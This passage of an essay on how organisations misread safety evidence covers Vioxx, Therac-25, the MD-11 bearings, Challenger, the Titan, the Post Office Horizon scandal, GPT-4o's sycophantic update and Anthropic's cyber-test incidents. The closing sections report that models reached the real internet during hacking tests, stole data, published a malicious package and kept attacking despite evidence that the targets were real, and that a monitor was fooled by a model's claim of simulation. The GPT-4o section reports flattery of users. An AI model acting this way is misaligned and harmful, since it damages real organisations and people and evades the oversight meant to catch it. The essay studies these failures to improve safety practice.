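| Protocol 091 | 13 / 3 | 14 / 8 |
| Protocol 078 | 21 / 9 | 15 / 9 |
| Both | 34 / 12 | 29 / 17 |

In the July report, Merck changed the period for counting deaths differently in the two trials, and both changes narrowed the gap between Vioxx and placebo deaths. For protocol 091, Merck extended the count to three months after the trial ended, which added five placebo deaths and one Vioxx death. For protocol 078, it excluded deaths that occurred more than 14 days after a patient stopped treatment, which removed six Vioxx deaths and no placebo deaths. Merck concluded in the report that the deaths showed no specific increased risk.

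Counting only deaths during treatment can be sound if a drug harms people only while they are taking it, because deaths long afterwards add noise. Psaty and Kronmal accept that the narrower count may then make the danger easier to detect. But it misses deaths the drug caused if the harm persists after treatment, or if the drug makes people ill enough to stop taking it before they die. An analyst who doesn't know which situation applies should report both counts. Merck had both, but the FDA did not receive the intention-to-treat data, which included deaths after treatment, until 2003, and then without detailed analysis.

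The FDA was suspicious even of the milder figures. In December 2001 it asked whether the people overseeing protocol 078 knew about the excess deaths in protocol 091 and had considered the ethics of continuing. Merck replied that the differences were small and "most consistent with chance fluctuations". It said that the trial had no monitoring board, and that it had not shown the data to the hospitals' ethics committees because it did not believe there was a safety issue. A month earlier, the company had circulated slides for an internal meeting that put the combined excess at about two and a half times the placebo rate. Chance alone would produce a result that extreme about one time in a thousand.

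The trial ran for roughly two more years, during which another 20 patients on Vioxx and 12 on placebo died. Psaty and Kronmal judged that a monitoring board would have stopped it early. By the end, the two trials had recorded 21 deaths from heart disease on Vioxx and 6 on placebo. Naproxen could not explain that difference, because the comparison groups were assigned placebo, not naproxen.

Kronmal had worked for a plaintiff's lawyer in a Vioxx lawsuit, which is a reason to read their commentary with some care. Merck called the charges "false, misleading or lack context", according to American Medical News (2008), and said it had provided complete mortality data. However, the most damaging numbers are Merck's own. They don't establish whether the executives who defended Vioxx had studied the April memo or believed it. It is easy to believe that someone sincerely accepted the naproxen hypothesis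 in 2000, but much harder if that person had seen the placebo comparison.

Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, more than four years after VIGOR had raised the question of heart risk. The evidence that led to the withdrawal came from a trial of whether the drug could prevent colon polyps, in 2,600 people with no known heart disease. *Failing the Public Health* (2004) reports that 3.5 percent of those on Vioxx had a heart attack or stroke, against 1.9 percent on placebo, or about one extra case for every 60 people taking the drug. Merck ended the trial early.

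### Therac-25

The makers of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer, at first believed an overdose was impossible, so they did not need another explanation for evidence of one. The machine could fire a weak electron beam straight at the patient, or a far stronger one through equipment that turned it into X-rays and spread it out. If the strong beam fired without that equipment in place, the patient received a massive overdose. Earlier models had separate hardware to prevent this, but the Therac-25 relied much more on software.

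The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads, and some of these patients probably received more than 15,000. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) traces how the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, responded each time.

After the first overdose, in Marietta, Georgia, the hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it. Three days later the company's engineers replied that it could not. AECL later told the FDA that nobody had reported the incident at the time, although the physicist had asked some odd questions.

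AECL took the second overdose, in Hamilton, Ontario, more seriously. It could not reproduce the fault, but suspected a faulty switch that told the computer the position of the machine's turntable. It changed the switch arrangement and the software, and announced that the machine was at least 100,000 times safer. But it also admitted that it could not be sure what had caused the accident, and without knowing the cause, it could not calculate how much the changes had reduced the risk.

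In December 1985 a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn. AECL wrote to the hospital that neither a malfunction nor an operator's mistake could have caused it, and gave two pages of technical reasons. Although the company had investigated the Hamilton overdose only months before, it added that there had apparently been no similar injuries.

After the fourth overdose, in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, two AECL engineers went to the hospital but could not reproduce the fault either. One reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient, and the company suggested that an electrical problem might have given the man a shock. AECL staff also said they knew of no other overexposures. An outside engineering firm found no electrical fault, and the hospital returned the machine to use on April 7, but it overdosed another patient four days later.

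This time the hospital's own physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could produce the fault at will. It occurred when an experienced operator corrected the treatment settings very quickly. AECL accepted the finding and told hospitals to disable the key used to go back and edit settings. The FDA objected that the company's notice did not explain the defect or the danger. The instruction also made operators responsible for avoiding the fault, although they had been using the machine as its designers intended.

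A sixth patient received an overdose in Yakima in January 1987 because of a different software error. AECL found that error too, but by then the regulators no longer relied on fixing errors one at a time. In February, the American and Canadian authorities asked for the machines to be taken out of routine use until AECL had made more fundamental changes.

Failing to reproduce a fault is some evidence against it, but only if the tests covered the conditions that trigger it. In software, those conditions may be a particular sequence of keystrokes typed within a few seconds, which an engineer testing slowly and methodically would never produce. AECL's claim that there were no similar cases was even weaker evidence, because the company kept the number of confirmed cases low by dismissing one injury after another, then used the low number to dismiss the next.

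### The MD-11 bearings

On 4 November 2025, UPS flight 2976, an MD-11 cargo aircraft, lost its left engine while taking off from Louisville, Kentucky. The crash killed the three pilots and 12 people on the ground. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found fatigue cracks in a bearing that helped attach the engine to the wing. The bearing sat inside two metal lugs, and both lugs had broken.

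Boeing, which took over the aircraft's original maker in 1997, had known about failures of this bearing since 2002. AVweb's *A Systems Safety Look at UPS Flight 2976* lists five failures from 2002 to 2009, at between 6,058 and 13,650 flight cycles (one take-off and landing each). In the first, one of the lugs was bent. In September 2007 mechanics found a broken bearing and a cracked lug on another aircraft.

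Boeing's safety review board decided that the 2007 case was "not a safety issue". Aviation Week reports that the board reasoned that a broken bearing would not make the lug joint fail, that a crack in a lug would hardly grow, and that if one lug broke, the other would hold. It also expected mechanics to inspect the assembly every 30 months and notice any damage. Most of these claims could be checked, and the bent and cracked lugs already gave Boeing reason to doubt the first one.

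Boeing then gave airlines its judgement without the evidence that might have overturned it. In 2008 it sent them a service letter, which is an advisory notice, that did not mention the cracked lug. A revised letter in February 2011 described four bearing failures on three aircraft but again left out damage to the lugs. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update*, Boeing told airlines in that letter that a bearing failure would not create a "safety of flight condition". Boeing offered a redesigned bearing for when an old one needed replacing, but did not prohibit airlines from fitting another of the old design.

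UPS read both letters and decided that the second required no further action. *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew off a plane* (Funk, 2026) reports that the airline, in its submission to investigators, said it had relied on Boeing's assurance that flight safety was not at stake. In the same letter, Boeing had also written that existing inspections were sufficient and that changes to the bearing inspection were warranted. UPS could have paid more attention to the second statement. One mechanic told investigators he had never heard of the 2011 letter (Insurance Journal, 2026).

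The inspections Boeing had counted on were also less frequent than it assumed. UPS's programme required visual checks of the engine mounting every 72 months. The accident aircraft last had them in 2021, according to AVweb's report on the NTSB hearing.

In 2014 Boeing asked the FAA to raise the limit for the first advanced structural inspection of parts that included the lugs from 19,900 cycles to 29,260. It supported the request with fatigue calculations from the aircraft's certification, although all five failures AVweb lists had happened well before the existing limit. The FAA agreed. The accident aircraft had flown 21,043 cycles, so it would have been due for the inspection under the old limit but not under the new one.

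None of this shows that Boeing's engineers privately thought the bearing was dangerous. Melanie Violette, an FAA adviser, testified that news of the crack in the lug never entered the formal safety process and that the decision might have been different if it had, which sounds like structural secrecy. Boeing no longer has its analysis of the 2002 failure, and its witness, Scott Hirsch, could not explain why the company had formally reviewed only some of the cases. The old classification is more puzzling because the aircraft's original maker had called failures of this part a safety-of-flight condition in a 1980 bulletin, according to what former crash investigator Jeff Guzzetti told The Philadelphia Inquirer.

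The NTSB has yet to determine the probable cause. Its chair said at the close of the May 2026 hearing that the board hoped to finish by May 2027 (NTSB, 2026). Inspectors have found broken or displaced bearing parts on three more UPS MD-11s. UPS has retired its MD-11 fleet, while FedEx resumed flying the type in May after the FAA approved a new maintenance plan. Airlines must now replace the bearing every 4,000 cycles, about a third sooner than the earliest of the five failures.

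## How surviving an incident is taken as evidence of safety

None of the MD-11 bearing failures between 2002 and 2009 caused a crash. A record like that can reassure an organisation even if luck played a part, because people tend to reason that the same thing has happened before and nothing went wrong. They are partly right, since each safe use is some evidence that a system is not extremely dangerous. But people often read too much into a short record, and they count narrow escapes as ordinary successes.

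### How much a clean record can show

Suppose that every use of a system carries the same probability of disaster, p, and that uses are independent. The probability of n uses without a disaster is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest risk reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually look for the value of p that would produce such a record only 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives p as roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this 95 percent upper bound on the risk per use the rule of three.

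NASA had flown 24 space shuttle missions before it launched *Challenger* in January 1986, according to Vice. With no shuttle lost on those missions, the 95 percent upper bound on the risk of losing one was about 12 percent per flight. The record therefore could not rule out a loss on about one flight in eight. It also didn't show that the risk was that high, because a much safer vehicle would have produced the same record.

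A short accident-free record is especially poor at distinguishing a fairly risky system from a very safe one. If the true risk of a loss was 1 in 100 per flight, NASA had a 79 percent chance of completing 24 flights without one. If it was 1 in 100,000, the chance was almost 100 percent. Someone who initially thought these two figures equally likely should have been only 56 percent confident in the safer one after those flights.

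Long records are much better evidence. After three million uses without a disaster, the upper bound on the risk per use falls to one in a million. An airline component can build up that kind of record, but a shuttle never could. NASA would have needed about 300,000 safe flights to support a risk estimate of 1 in 100,000 from the flight record alone.

The rule also assumes that every use involves essentially the same system under similar conditions, and that the risk does not grow as parts wear out. These assumptions often fail. Launches in mild weather, for example, are a poor guide to a launch in freezing weather. Barkett and colleagues raise a similar problem with AI models, whose capabilities change from one generation to the next. They recommend that developers gather new safety evidence for each generation instead of relying on the history of earlier releases.

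Even when the assumptions hold, the only fact the rule uses about each flight is whether it ended in disaster. It leaves out burnt seals that an engineer finds after a safe landing, even though they may be a reason to think the risk is higher than before.

### Challenger

Each of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters was built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had not designed the rings to burn, but after the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, its engineers found that gas had eroded one ring by about a twentieth of an inch.

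Thiokol later investigated the erosion by testing rings that it had damaged on purpose, and found that they could hold the pressure with nearly twice as much rubber missing as the erosion had removed. There was also a second ring behind the first. For these reasons, managers at Thiokol and NASA accepted some erosion and kept flying the shuttle.

In January 1985 a shuttle took off after a very cold night, with its booster joints at about 53°F (12°C). Engineers later found soot had blown past the first sealing ring in two joints. Thiokol told NASA that the cold had made this more likely and that it could happen again, but called the condition acceptable. On a flight three months later, a first ring failed to seal at all and gas eroded the second. NASA then imposed a formal constraint on further launches, but Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, waived it for each flight that followed.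 In July, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned of "a catastrophe of the highest order" in a memo to his company.

Vaughan called this sequence normalization of deviance. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, thought it was backwards to treat damage that a joint had survived as proof of a safety margin. He compared NASA's reasoning to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette. NASA had claimed a safety factor of three because gas had eroded an O-ring to only a third of the depth at which it would fail. But a safety factor is supposed to be the extra load a structure can carry without any damage. If a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under the load it was built for, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

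On the evening of January 27, 1986, with a freezing night forecast, Thiokol's engineers recommended to NASA by teleconference that it not launch below 53°F, the lowest temperature for which they had flight data. Their case looked inconsistent because a flight at 75°F had also produced soot, though the coldest flight had produced the worst. Mulloy challenged the recommendation. George Hardy, another NASA manager, said he was appalled by it, though he would not launch against the contractor's advice.

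Thiokol asked for a few minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. One executive told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then overruled the engineers and told NASA to go ahead with the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, and all seven astronauts died.

When the engineers looked for an effect of temperature, they compared only the flights with damaged rings and left out the undamaged ones, which contained better evidence than anyone used that night. When the commission included them, it found damage on 3 of the 20 launches at 66°F or above and on all 4 of the launches at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, all four of the coldest flights would have damage by chance about one time in 300. That figure slightly overstates the case, because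 the commission chose the dividing temperature after seeing the results. Even so, including the undamaged flights would have made the pattern far easier to see than it was in Thiokol's charts. Undamaged flights can be valuable evidence if someone compares them with the damaged ones instead of just counting them.

Feynman also found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 flights, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The programme eventually lost 2 shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, which is much closer to the engineers' estimate.

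NASA could have based its risk estimate on the history of other rockets, as a range safety officer had done. The officer found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier flights had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought that careful selection and inspection of parts might get the risk below 1 in 100, but he saw no basis for an estimate of 1 in 100,000.

NASA's analysts had forecast many deaths in the Apollo programme, and the agency stopped making such forecasts, partly because they could damage the programme. When the moon landings succeeded, the analysts seemed to have been too pessimistic. Another explanation is that the risk was high and Apollo's engineers worked obsessively to reduce it, in which case success was a poor reason to be more relaxed about the shuttle.

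### Experiments on near misses

Even people with no stake in a project judge narrow escapes too kindly, so NASA's culture may not fully explain Challenger. In the first study in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate the manager of a space mission. Each participant read a version in which the manager's decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Managers who had a near miss got ratings similar to those who succeeded, and both were rated significantly higher than those who failed. An organisation that judges managers this way will reward some of them for being lucky.

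Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change what people do next. Participants operated a simulated Mars rover and decided each day whether to drive it and risk damaging its wheels. In one experiment, everyone saw the same failure data, but some participants also received a paragraph about earlier near misses. Those participants tended to choose the riskier option. The researchers attribute this to a difference between calculated risk and felt risk. A person can see the same odds as before and still feel safer after hearing about a near miss.

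Some of that shift could be reasonable, since a rover that survives several storms may be tougher than its operators assumed. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation but thought that the feeling of safety was driving the decisions. The choice is easiest to call a mistake when people already have good failure data, because a few more survivals should hardly change their estimate.

Whether a near miss reassures people can depend on how they interpret it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) presented people with decisions about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took fewer precautions. When they saw it as a disaster that almost happened, the effect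 reversed and they took more. The pattern appeared among people with different amounts of real experience of the hazards.

If a near miss can be read as evidence of either safety or danger, the wording of an incident report matters a good deal. Someone describing the April 1985 flight could say that the joint's backup seal had contained the gas or, just as accurately, that the first seal had failed and the second had started to burn.

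Participants lose nothing if they choose badly in a hypothetical hurricane, so these experiments probably cannot measure how large the effect is in a real organisation. Some evidence suggests that it also occurs when people have their own money at stake. Heinrich, Seifert and Then cite field data from the 1970s on homeowners who escaped flood damage by luck and then let their flood insurance lapse. A writer for AIHA, an American association of workplace-health specialists, calls the research "unequivocal" that people more often find near misses reassuring than alarming. The writer adds that safety professionals are nearly alone in routinely treating near misses as warnings.

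### Whether organisations learn from failure

NASA's treatment of falling foam looks like the same bias on a larger scale. In 2002 the shuttle *Atlantis* lost a piece of foam insulation during launch but returned safely, and the agency investigated only briefly. A few months later foam struck *Columbia*, and the damage destroyed the shuttle on its return, killing seven astronauts. strategy+business reports that investigators then reviewed 30,000 documents, conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. NASA could have learned much of what it needed to know from the *Atlantis* foam loss.

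Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai tested the broader idea in 2010 using the records of organisations that launch rockets into orbit. They found that organisations improved more after failures than after successes, and that what they learned from failure lasted longer. Some of the improvement might have happened anyway, because an unreliable new rocket has more room to improve than an established one. A failed launch also gives engineers wreckage and data to study, and usually the money to study them. Even so, the result fits the experiments well, since an organisation that counts its near misses as successes will learn relatively little from them.

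In a study of drug makers published in 2015, Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler found that a serious error led a company to focus more on safety and less on other goals, such as innovation, but that this effect weakened over time and the company became more likely to make another serious error. According to OHS Insider's *Why Do Big Companies Continue to Make the Same Safety Mistakes?*, the researchers attributed the weakening to staff turnover, reorganisation, investor pressure and the complacency that follows a long period without serious errors. Polidoro thinks companies cannot concentrate equally on safety and on everything else, so they alternate between them.

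The two field studies are hard to reconcile, because one found that lessons from failure last fairly well and the other found that companies forget them. The difference may lie in what each industry has to remember. Once rocket engineers redesign a faulty valve, it stays redesigned even if everyone who worked on it leaves. A drug company's willingness to delay a profitable product depends on whether people still care about an error that may have happened ten years earlier.

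Management also seems to affect how much an organisation learns without a disaster. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, Madsen found that NASA recorded near misses better and used them more when its leaders stressed both safety and the importance of the project. Columbia flew when staff were reporting few near misses. This makes the bias look less like a fixed part of human psychology, although the experiments had already shown that it can be reversed.

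### How airline investigators judge near misses

The clearest exception to the experiments comes from people whose job is to review near misses. *Analyzing Near-Miss Events*, a London School of Economics discussion paper by Macrae (2007), describes his doctoral research on 26 investigators at five airlines and two national air safety agencies. He spent about 400 hours observing those at the main airline, which handled about 8,000 incident reports a year, and discussed 464 reports with them.

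Standard guidance on risk management tells people to estimate how likely an event is to cause harm and how bad the harm could be. The investigators mostly asked instead what had stopped an incident from becoming a catastrophe, and what would have stopped it if that had failed too. If they had judged reports by the worst possible outcome, one of them said, "every incident would be a catastrophe", because almost any minor fault could contribute to a crash in the wrong circumstances. Estimates of likelihood were little help either, because airliners have so many layers of protection that the estimated chance of a crash from any single fault was tiny and very uncertain.

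A successful rescue can therefore look alarming. Suppose a crew is flying towards a hillside and pulls up after an automatic warning. The warning system has worked and nobody is hurt, but the investigators regarded this as about as bad as an incident could get, because the warning was the last protection left. They worried much less about a traffic alert if the crew had already seen the other aircraft and air traffic control was also watching it.

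The investigators also looked at more than whether a defence was present. A ground warning, for example, is useful only if the crew has the training and procedures to respond to it. In one case, passengers reported an electrical smell, and engineers blamed debris around some wires. They cleared it and switched the entertainment system back on for the return flight. A later inspection found screws driven through the wiring. The investigators did not think the safe return flight excused the first diagnosis, and the incident made them doubt how well the airline's engineers traced faults.

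The same approach would have made the shuttle's boosters look much less safe. On the April 1985 flight, the first ring had failed and the second was eroding, so the flight came close to disaster. The number of earlier safe flights would hardly have affected the assessment.

Expertise alone cannot explain why the investigators differed from Dillon and Tinsley's participants, who included NASA staff and contractors. The investigators worked in units separate from the people running the flights, and nobody expected them to keep the schedule. They also saw thousands of failures a year, including their own past misreadings, which seems to have made them cautious about any single reassuring result. The participants rated a fictional manager once, with no routine to rely on and no feedback.

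Macrae studied how investigators reason and did not compare crash rates, so his work does not show that this method prevents accidents. The investigators also had no executive authority to act on their conclusions, so a manager who saw the same incident as a success could still decide to carry on.

### The Titan submersible

OceanGate, a company based in Washington State, took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in a submersible called *Titan*. Its pressure hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder glued to titanium ends. The hull carried acoustic sensors, as well as strain gauges that measured how far it stretched or compressed. Stockton Rush, the chief executive, said this monitoring would give ample warning before the hull failed.

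On July 15, 2022, as the Titan approached the surface on Dive 80, the people inside and a crew member in a small boat above heard a loud bang. According to the US Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (August 2025), five of the eight acoustic sensors registered a very large signal, and the other three were probably broken. Some strain readings shifted in the same fraction of a second.

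Rush told staff that the vessel had probably shifted in its frame, and that deep-sea vehicles make a lot of noise as the pressure changes. Something like that was possible, but OceanGate checked only the outside of the hull, most of which was under a protective coating, and did not remove the lining that hid the inside. Even inspecting both surfaces might not have revealed a separation between layers within the carbon fibre, which investigators think caused the bang. A contractor who was unhappy with Rush's answer flew home after a conversation with the director of administration. She testified that the director accused her of having a bad attitude and lacking an "explorer mindset". The director disputes this account.

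The Titan returned to the Titanic four days later. On earlier dives, the strain in the hull had changed in a straight line with depth. On Dive 81 and the two dives after it, one gauge no longer followed that line in the top 500 metres, and other gauges also showed changes. The director of engineering had noticed the shift during Dive 80 and told Rush, but neither had the expertise to interpret it. OceanGate plotted strain against time, which hid the change that was obvious when investigators plotted the same data against depth.

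The NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) concludes that OceanGate should have taken the vessel out of service immediately after Dive 80. An experienced submersible operator had already warned Rush in 2019, after hearing cracking in the Titan's first hull, that the noise could mean a defect. Rush continued the test dives. A later inspection found a large crack, and OceanGate eventually scrapped that hull.

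The US Coast Guard blames the decision to continue mainly on financial pressure, operational demands and Rush's overconfidence. Passengers paid in advance and OceanGate spent the money on running the company, so when dives were cancelled it had customers to satisfy and had set nothing aside for refunds. The monitoring system made it easier to carry on, because Rush could assume it would warn him in time. But the system reset after every dive and kept no running total of damage. OceanGate had also never tested a full-size hull to failure, so nobody knew what a reliable warning would look like.

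The dive numbers also gave a misleading picture of the Titan's record. The last dive was number 88, and 87 earlier dives without a disaster would put the upper bound on the risk at about 3.4 percent. But 49 of the dives in OceanGate's count belonged to the scrapped hull, and many others were shallow tests. By the US Coast Guard's count, the final hull had reached the Titanic or its depth only 13 times. The upper bound would have been about 21 percent even if all 13 dives had been uneventful and the hull had been as good as new, and neither was true after Dive 80.

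OceanGate left the Titan outdoors through the Newfoundland winter without buying a cover, which would have cost 1,750 Canadian dollars plus tax. In 2023 it towed the vessel nearly 3,000 nautical miles through the North Atlantic. On June 12, during Dive 87, swells slammed the Titan against its launch platform for about 45 minutes. When two passengers worried that the hull might have fractured, Rush told them it was basically "indestructible". Investigators found no record that anyone inspected the Titan afterwards.

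Six days later the hull imploded on its way to the Titanic, killing all five people aboard, including Rush, who was piloting. His presence is strong evidence that he believed the vessel was safe, just as owning a Pinto is strong evidence that Gioia believed the car was safe. But being aboard does not excuse Rush for encouraging his passengers to rely on 49 dives made in a different hull.

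## How organisations rely on their own reassuring tests and experts

Rush relied on a monitoring system that his own company had designed and his staff interpreted. Most organisations are in a similar position after an incident, because they own the system and the records and employ the people who understand them. They choose which tests to run, what to measure, which experts to ask and what to ask them. They also decide whether to search old records for incidents that nobody noticed. Any of these choices can make the evidence more reassuring than it should be, even if everyone is honest.

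Passing a test is reassuring only if a dangerous system would probably have failed it. Suppose one system in ten is dangerous, and a test passes every safe system but misses half of the dangerous ones. A pass then lowers the chance of danger from 10 percent to about 5 percent. If the test misses 95 percent of dangerous systems, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9.5 percent, and repeating the test does not help if it misses the same systems each time. People tend to design tests for dangers they have already thought of, so the miss rate for other dangers is probably high, and nobody has measured it.

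### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The chatbot flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update and within days explained what had gone wrong in a blog post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI's automated tests had generally looked good before the launch. The company had also run an A/B test, in which a small group of users got the new version while others kept the old one, and the small group seemed to like it. OpenAI had also asked experienced staff to talk to the model, in what it calls a vibe check, and some of them said the model felt slightly off. By OpenAI's account, they worried more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. A member of the testing team later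 told The New York Times that the model had seemed too eager to prolong conversations and had praised users extravagantly.

OpenAI had discussed sycophancy as a risk for some time, but none of its launch tests measured it. It therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because a few people had a bad feeling about it. It released the update because users had responded well, and has since said this was the wrong decision.

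The A/B test was misleading because many people enjoy flattery, at least for a while, so a model could score better by being more sycophantic. OpenAI had also begun to use users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra signal in training, which it believes weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI was therefore using users' approval both to train the model and to judge it. The testers' impressions were vague, but they were the only evidence that did not depend on whether users were pleased.

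The update reached all users on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions as an interim measure. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The response was fast and caused fairly little disruption, since OpenAI had a working older model to restore and customers lost nothing they needed.

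OpenAI said it would start measuring sycophancy before launches and let some users try new versions early. More importantly, it promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. That rule would have given the testers' unease more weight in April, but someone at OpenAI must still decide how much unease is enough to block a launch. People later sued the company over harms they blamed on the chatbot's agreeableness.

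### The Post Office and Horizon

Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT, so its users soon exposed the fault by comparing examples in public. The people who noticed faults in the British Post Office's accounting system mostly worked alone, and the Post Office accused many of them of stealing.

The Post Office, which the British government owns, began installing the Horizon system in its branches in 1999. Fujitsu supplied it through a company it had taken over. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of the branches, and the Post Office held them responsible for shortfalls that appeared in Horizon. Some of these shortfalls existed only in the software. The Post Office demanded the money anyway and often prosecuted. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases based on Horizon data.

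In 2010 the Post Office's managing director, David Smith, asked Rod Ismay, a senior manager in the accounting department, to respond to growing criticism of the Horizon system. Ismay wrote a reassuring report, and later told the public inquiry that Smith had wanted the reasons for confidence in Horizon and had not asked for a balanced investigation. Ismay also advised against an independent review. He warned that the Post Office would have to disclose it in court, and that any sign that the Post Office doubted its own system could halt the prosecutions. Ismay may well have honestly answered the question he was given, but anyone who read his report as an investigation would have been far too reassured by it.

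The Post Office's technical assurance came mainly from Fujitsu. Gareth Jenkins, a senior engineer there, gave evidence in several prosecutions, including that of Seema Misra, a subpostmaster who went to prison in 2010 while pregnant. Jenkins was an obvious choice because few people knew Horizon as well as he did, but he worked for the company that had supplied it. Defendants had no comparable expert and little access to the records needed to challenge him.

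The Post Office then treated the convictions as evidence that Horizon worked. Paula Vennells, the chief executive, told members of parliament in 2012 that every prosecution involving Horizon had gone in the Post Office's favour. This was untrue, since juries had acquitted several people. Even a perfect record would have proved little, because many defendants had pleaded guilty to a lesser charge to avoid prison. The makers of the Therac-25 had used a similarly circular argument about injuries.

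Under pressure from MPs, the Post Office had hired outside forensic accountants, Second Sight. In July 2013 the firm reported that it had so far found no system-wide fault, but that the Post Office had told it about defects affecting 76 branches. Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office on its prosecutions, realised that Jenkins had known about bugs that he left out of his court evidence. On July 15 Clarke advised that Jenkins had breached his duty to the courts, that his credibility was "fatally undermined" and that the Post Office should not use him as an expert again. Jenkins has since told the inquiry that nobody properly explained an expert witness's duties to him.

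The board met the next day. Directors discussed Second Sight's findings and worried about claims for wrongful prosecution. But the Post Office's top lawyer, Susan Crichton, waited outside while Vennells presented the matter. The chair, Alice Perkins, and other directors have said they did not see Clarke's advice at the time. The board therefore knew that past convictions might be open to challenge, but not that the Post Office's own barrister had discredited the witness whose evidence supported some of them. The Post Office stopped using Jenkins and had its lawyers review past cases, but it did not give the advice to the people he had testified against, who learned of it only during their appeals in 2020.

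In 2014 the Post Office hired the accounting firm Deloitte to review the assurances it had about Horizon. Deloitte reviewed documents but did not test whether the system's controls worked. Even an independent firm can offer little protection if the client asks a narrow question.

In December 2019 the High Court ruled that the original version of Horizon was not remotely robust. The public inquiry, led by Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its report in July 2025. It found that some senior and junior Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that the system could make errors, while the organisation "maintained the fiction" that its data was always accurate. At least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal. The phrase "or at least should have known" leaves open whether employees defended Horizon out of calculation or sincere belief. Sincere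 belief is more plausible in a director who saw only summaries than in anyone who had read Clarke's advice.

### The incidents in Anthropic's files

An organisation may also have the evidence it needs without having looked at it. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which a Claude model had reached the open internet and broken into a real organisation's systems.

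Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that had built the tests. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and took credentials and several hundred rows of data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one of them, but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

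Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day the search began, as soon as it saw signs that Claude might have been online. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By the end of August it had restarted the tests with stronger isolation and a monitor that blocks escape attempts as they happen, but some of the training remained paused. This response was much firmer than the one OpenAI's on-call staff recommended on June 27, though the decision was also easier because OpenAI's incident had just shown how such a test could go wrong.

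The delay before the search is harder to excuse. Anthropic had watched some high-risk tests in real time, but it generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards, which is a poor way to find rare events. The three incidents involved six runs, so a random sample of 1 percent of runs would have had only about a 6 percent chance of including any of the six. For a 95 percent chance, reviewers would have had to read about two-fifths of all the runs, and they would still have had to recognise the incidents. In a separate check of training environments, an automated system had flagged real faults that some human reviewers then dismissed as false alarms.

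In August, while gathering records for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, Anthropic staff found a set of runs that the July search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million records that the software flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

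That result is fairly reassuring, because the wider search covered far more than hacking tests and recovered every known case. But with only four known cases, this is a limited test of how much the search misses. Claude was also reviewing the conduct of other Claude models, and Anthropic found that this kind of review can fail. When Anthropic tried one of its new monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor accepted the model's written claim that its surroundings were simulated and did not flag the incident.

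Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed too. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment (their tendency to behave as their developers intend). It based this judgement largely on the models' written reasoning, in which they repeatedly wrote that they were in a simulation. It was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models had stopped.

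By September both points looked weaker. Anthropic had restarted Mythos 5 from partway through the incident and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the targets were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but attacked anyway, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the earlier steps, were much more likely to recognise a real system. The research model that had stopped usually carried on when researchers reran it, so its restraint may have been luck. Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it should not have made such strong claims about their beliefs based on what they said.

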